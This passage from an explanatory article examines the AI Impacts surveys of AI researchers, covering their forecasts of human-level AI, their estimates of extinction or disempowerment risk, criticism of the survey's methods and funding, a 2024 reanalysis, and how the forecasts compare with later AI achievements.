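The format of the survey may partly explain why some tasks got later dates in 2023 than in 2016. Respondents answered in years from the present, and the team kept every task from 2016 on the list whether or not AI could already do it. If the 2016 forecast for a task was 2021, any forecast made in 2023 had to be later, even from someone who thought AI had already succeeded. This can't explain the later dates for tasks that people in 2016 had expected to take decades, such as surgery. The shift in HLMI forecasts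 is therefore probably better evidence of a change in general mood after ChatGPT than of a careful task-by-task revision of what AI still had to learn.

AI Impacts also asked what would happen after HLMI, a question close to its research on sudden progress. One survey question presented the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In both rounds, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median respondent also thought machines vastly better than humans at every profession were unlikely within two years of HLMI (10%) but more likely than not within thirty (60%).

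### What respondents expected AI to do to people

Every respondent who reached the end of the survey considered a catastrophic outcome in two ways. The first question told people to assume that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." The second came in three versions, and each person got one of them. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species," but they differed in the cause or the time limit. The results for 2023 were:

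| Question | Median | Mean | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome of HLMI | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet it had the higher median in both rounds. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that this might be noise, since different people had answered each version, or that a specific story might seem more plausible than a general one. The same pattern appeared in 2023 with much larger groups, which makes noise a less convincing explanation.

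The groups also differ less than their medians do. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% or 10%. When 51% of a group answers 10% or more, the median is 10%, and when 47% does, the median drops to 5%. A four-percentage-point gap between the groups was enough to double the median, so neither median is very informative on its own.

The figures don't give a probability for extinction alone, because no question separated it from "disempowerment", which covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. AI Impacts says that some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. The figures therefore don't support the claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction.

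In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but respondents did not rate an extremely bad outcome as more likely. The median probability stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

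More respondents were worried about nearer problems. The spread of false information ranked first among eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Next were the manipulation of public opinion (79%) and dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%). These answers don't distinguish between scenarios respondents thought likely and those they thought would be terrible if they happened.

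In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, meaning work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, up from 49% in 2016. Almost all of this increase had happened by the summer of 2022, when the figure was 69%, so ChatGPT and the public debate that followed can't have caused it. The share who wanted "much more" priority rose from 14% in 2016 to 33% in 2022 and 34% in 2023.

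Despite this support, respondents were divided on how fast AI should progress. When AI Impacts asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% the same speed and 38% faster. Respondents were also lukewarm about one of the field's central problems, that an advanced AI might pursue exactly the goal it was given rather than what people wanted. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

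## How the survey has fared since 2024

When AI Impacts released the results of its 2023 survey in January 2024, most headlines were about a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Some of the researchers invited to take part objected that month, and Scientific American reported their complaints in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace replied briefly in that article and at length in an FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025.

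### Who answers and who doesn't

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who already expect a catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, never replied to her invitation. She suspected that the survey attracted junior researchers and people keen to be heard, and she objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Both complaints point to non-response bias, which a large sample doesn't correct. About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't answer.

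Grace's first reply is that hardly anyone dropped out. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if the 5% who left were the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the question on extinction, the true median would be the current 45th percentile, where the answer is still 5%. The argument is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished according to Grace and colleagues, and it doesn't address people who never started.

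Her second reply is stronger. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was again 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest. People who worry about AI for a living may well be overrepresented in the survey, but their answers don't explain the 5% median.

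This leaves open how much the results are affected by people like Dietterich, who don't respond because they dislike the questions. A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that they might be 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks the real share is lower. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. By a rough calculation, if 10% of non-respondents would have given a lower chance and the rest resembled the respondents, the share among everyone contacted would be 53%, and the median would still be at least 5%. The median would drop below 5% if such objectors made up about 16% of non-respondents.

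In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link to explain why. Twelve out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Twelve volunteers are too few to support much of a conclusion about why others declined.

AI Impacts also found that women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for their lower response rate would therefore raise the survey's overall estimates of those probabilities.

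A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues offers a partial check. It sampled people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the conferences AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022, and about 20% responded. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The AI Impacts median was already 5% in 2016, so a general rise in concern can't explain the difference. The true figure for the field may be somewhat below 5%, though probably not far below. Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to see whether the people this attracts answer differently. That would test for bias more directly than anything AI Impacts has tried.

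### Whether 5% means 5%

Other complaints were about wording. Dietterich pointed out that respondents had to assume in some questions that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, which not every researcher accepts. The question about long-run outcomes did require this assumption, but the three questions about extinction or disempowerment did not, and their medians were at least as high.

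Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. But the version that named a general cause, loss of control, had the highest median, so vagueness doesn't seem to have inflated the estimates. That median was inconsistently higher than the one for AI in general, which includes loss of control. This suggests that Dietterich is right that most respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis.

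The most unsettling evidence on wording comes from a 2023 report by Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked college graduates, in more than one way, for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. In one version they first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The answers to that version were almost a million times lower. A drop of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

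Grace gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers say 5% when they mean something minuscule. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they were all confused too. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers similar to the others' or slightly higher. She adds that she knows of only one time researchers have seen the effect, and that the lower answers may not be more reliable.

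The argument about whole numbers is the weakest of these, because the college graduates moved from ordinary percentages to tiny fractions when the format changed. The lightning example may have lowered their answers, just as a percentage format may raise answers. AI Impacts already assigns different wordings to respondents at random, so it could include the "1 in X" version in its next survey to test whether the format changes researchers' answers. Until then, the best evidence that researchers mean something like 5% is a similar result from Karger and colleagues, who asked people with expertise in AI for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 3%, while superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.38%.

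Asking for the probability of extinction also chooses the topic for respondents. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as evidence that existential risk is not researchers' main concern. Grace criticizes the method of this survey, which had a response rate of 4% and excluded about a fifth of the completed answers. But the two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about false information, the top concern in AI Impacts' own survey.

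### The funders

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that has come to treat AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Some researchers told Scientific American that this funding might have shaped the survey's questions about existential risk.

In the FAQ, Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please anyone. She also thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then introduce bias for the funders' sake. In 2024 she told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the idea of AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed.

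Her point about easy funding is a good answer to the suspicion that funders put pressure on the team. It is a weaker answer to the milder worry that donors who care about extinction pay for surveys that ask about it. Such donors wouldn't need to request a result, because their choice of whom to fund already influences which questions get asked. However, the oldest of these questions predates Open Philanthropy's first grant, and the median answer to it was the same in 2016 and 2023. AI Impacts added the three questions on extinction or disempowerment later.

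The acknowledgements in the 2025 journal paper list nearly fifty people for their help, including Jaan Tallinn, a funder, and two people from Open Philanthropy: Ajeya Cotra, one of the two investigators named for its 2020 grant, and Alexander Berger, its chief executive when the paper came out. The acknowledgements don't describe what any of them did. They show that the researchers and their funders were in contact, which is common in a small field, but they aren't evidence that a funder changed a question. AI Impacts preregistered its plan for the 2023 analysis and published the questions and anonymized answers, so skeptics can check the results.

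### The 2024 reanalysis

In December 2024 AI Impacts published *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a detailed critique of how it had been combining answers. The paper reworked the 2023 data and made four changes.

The first was to merge the two questions about human-level AI. Adamczewski treats HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. He argues that people will remember a single headline date whatever the researchers do, and that separate results let readers pick the one they like. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for human-level AI. All seven gave the HLMI date, and only one also gave the later FAOL date.

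Adamczewski also replaced the mean of respondents' probabilities for each year with the median. If five people give 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 95%, the mean is 32% and the median is 5%. The choice matters most for FAOL, where many respondents give probabilities close to 0% for 2080 and 2100, many give probabilities close to 100%, and few are in between.

The other two changes hardly affect the dates. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curve with one that passes through all three of a respondent's points, which a gamma curve often can't do. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve put it at 99.98%. He also charted the range of opinion, whereas earlier charts showed a random selection of individual forecasts.

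| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published paper has 2116, not 2110, for a 50% chance of FAOL.)

The new headline date is therefore 26 years later than the HLMI date of 2047 and about 40 years earlier than the FAOL date. One reader shared the reanalysis on the forum LessWrong under the title *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* and offered to bet against people who expect AI much sooner. The title is accurate for people who had heard only the HLMI date.

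But 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that still disagree. Adamczewski says he has moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement, but very low confidence in the median, which he chose mainly for convenience. If respondents misread the FAOL question, merging it with HLMI means their mistake also affects the 2073 figure.

His best-supported recommendation is to report the disagreement. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave full automation probabilities from 1% to 60%, and a quarter gave less than 1%. He would rather people say that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103 than quote a single year.

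### The forecasts against events

Enough time has passed since the 2023 survey to check a few of its forecasts. The clearest miss is in mathematics. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI in November 2026, some 24 years before the forecast date.

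Respondents had expected AI to routinely prove theorems worthy of a top journal by about 2045. That date also looks much too late, because AI has solved other famous open problems besides the Riemann hypothesis. Respondents had also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do either kind of mathematics. An early sign that this order might be wrong came nine months after the survey closed, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

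The programming forecasts look better. Grace and colleagues reported at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same for fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for a particular use). AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so AI can probably already do both tasks, a little earlier than forecast.

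A 50% date should be too late about half the time, so even if the survey's 39 task forecasts were perfectly calibrated, around half of the tasks would arrive early, and those would be the ones in the news. A fair test would score every task on the same day, including any that are overdue. How early a task arrived is more informative than whether it was early. The combined forecast gave only a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and respondents expected HLMI a few years before a solution to the famous open problem. They probably thought a solution by 2026 was at least as unlikely.

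The two wrong forecasts about mathematics are not fully independent evidence, since the same advances in reasoning would let AI do both tasks sooner. But they do suggest that respondents underestimated AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

This doesn't mean the HLMI date is 24 years too late. HLMI covers every task, including installing the wiring in a house, so its date depends on the last task machines learn to do. Respondents also didn't derive one forecast from the other. They put HLMI at 2047 and the famous open problem at 2050, although a machine that can do every task should already be able to solve the problem. The proof removes one obstacle to HLMI but not the physical ones. It is a reason to expect HLMI somewhat earlier than respondents did, but we can't calculate from the survey how much earlier.

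Newer forecasts disagree. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both appear close to the HLMI date.

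However, the panel was forecasting a different milestone, AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is easier to reach than HLMI in that it excludes physical work, but harder in that it requires AI to outperform top professionals. The panel also gave its dates on the assumption that the milestone would arrive this century, which excludes the possibility of a much longer wait. On balance, the panel was probably more cautious than the AI Impacts respondents were in 2023. It answered before the Riemann proof, and its members might give earlier dates now.

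### The missing 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and those answers would show whether expectations kept moving after the 13-year shift in the HLMI date. The results do not seem to be out. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer evidence in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon." In the October 2025 FAQ, which she wrote partly to prevent misunderstandings of those results, she described them as "coming soon." The page still had that wording in June 2026, and a reader had left a comment trying to prompt an update.

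The group has published little else in that time. The AI Impacts blog published often in 2024, with posts on arguments for existential risk, how environmentalism became a partisan cause in the United States, and an essay competition with $25,000 in prizes. After a post that December announcing Adamczewski's reanalysis, the next was the FAQ, more than ten months later. The journal version of the 2022 and 2023 results also came out in October 2025, about two years after the 2023 survey closed. The slowdown fits the group's loss of staff.

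The delay makes the 2024 forecasts less useful, because respondents answered before most of AI's recent successes in mathematics. The forecasts would already be a historical record, but they would still show how researchers' expectations changed in the year after the 2023 survey. AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for future rounds. If it also adopts his way of combining the answers, it will need to publish the old calculation alongside the new one to keep the 2023 and 2024 results comparable.
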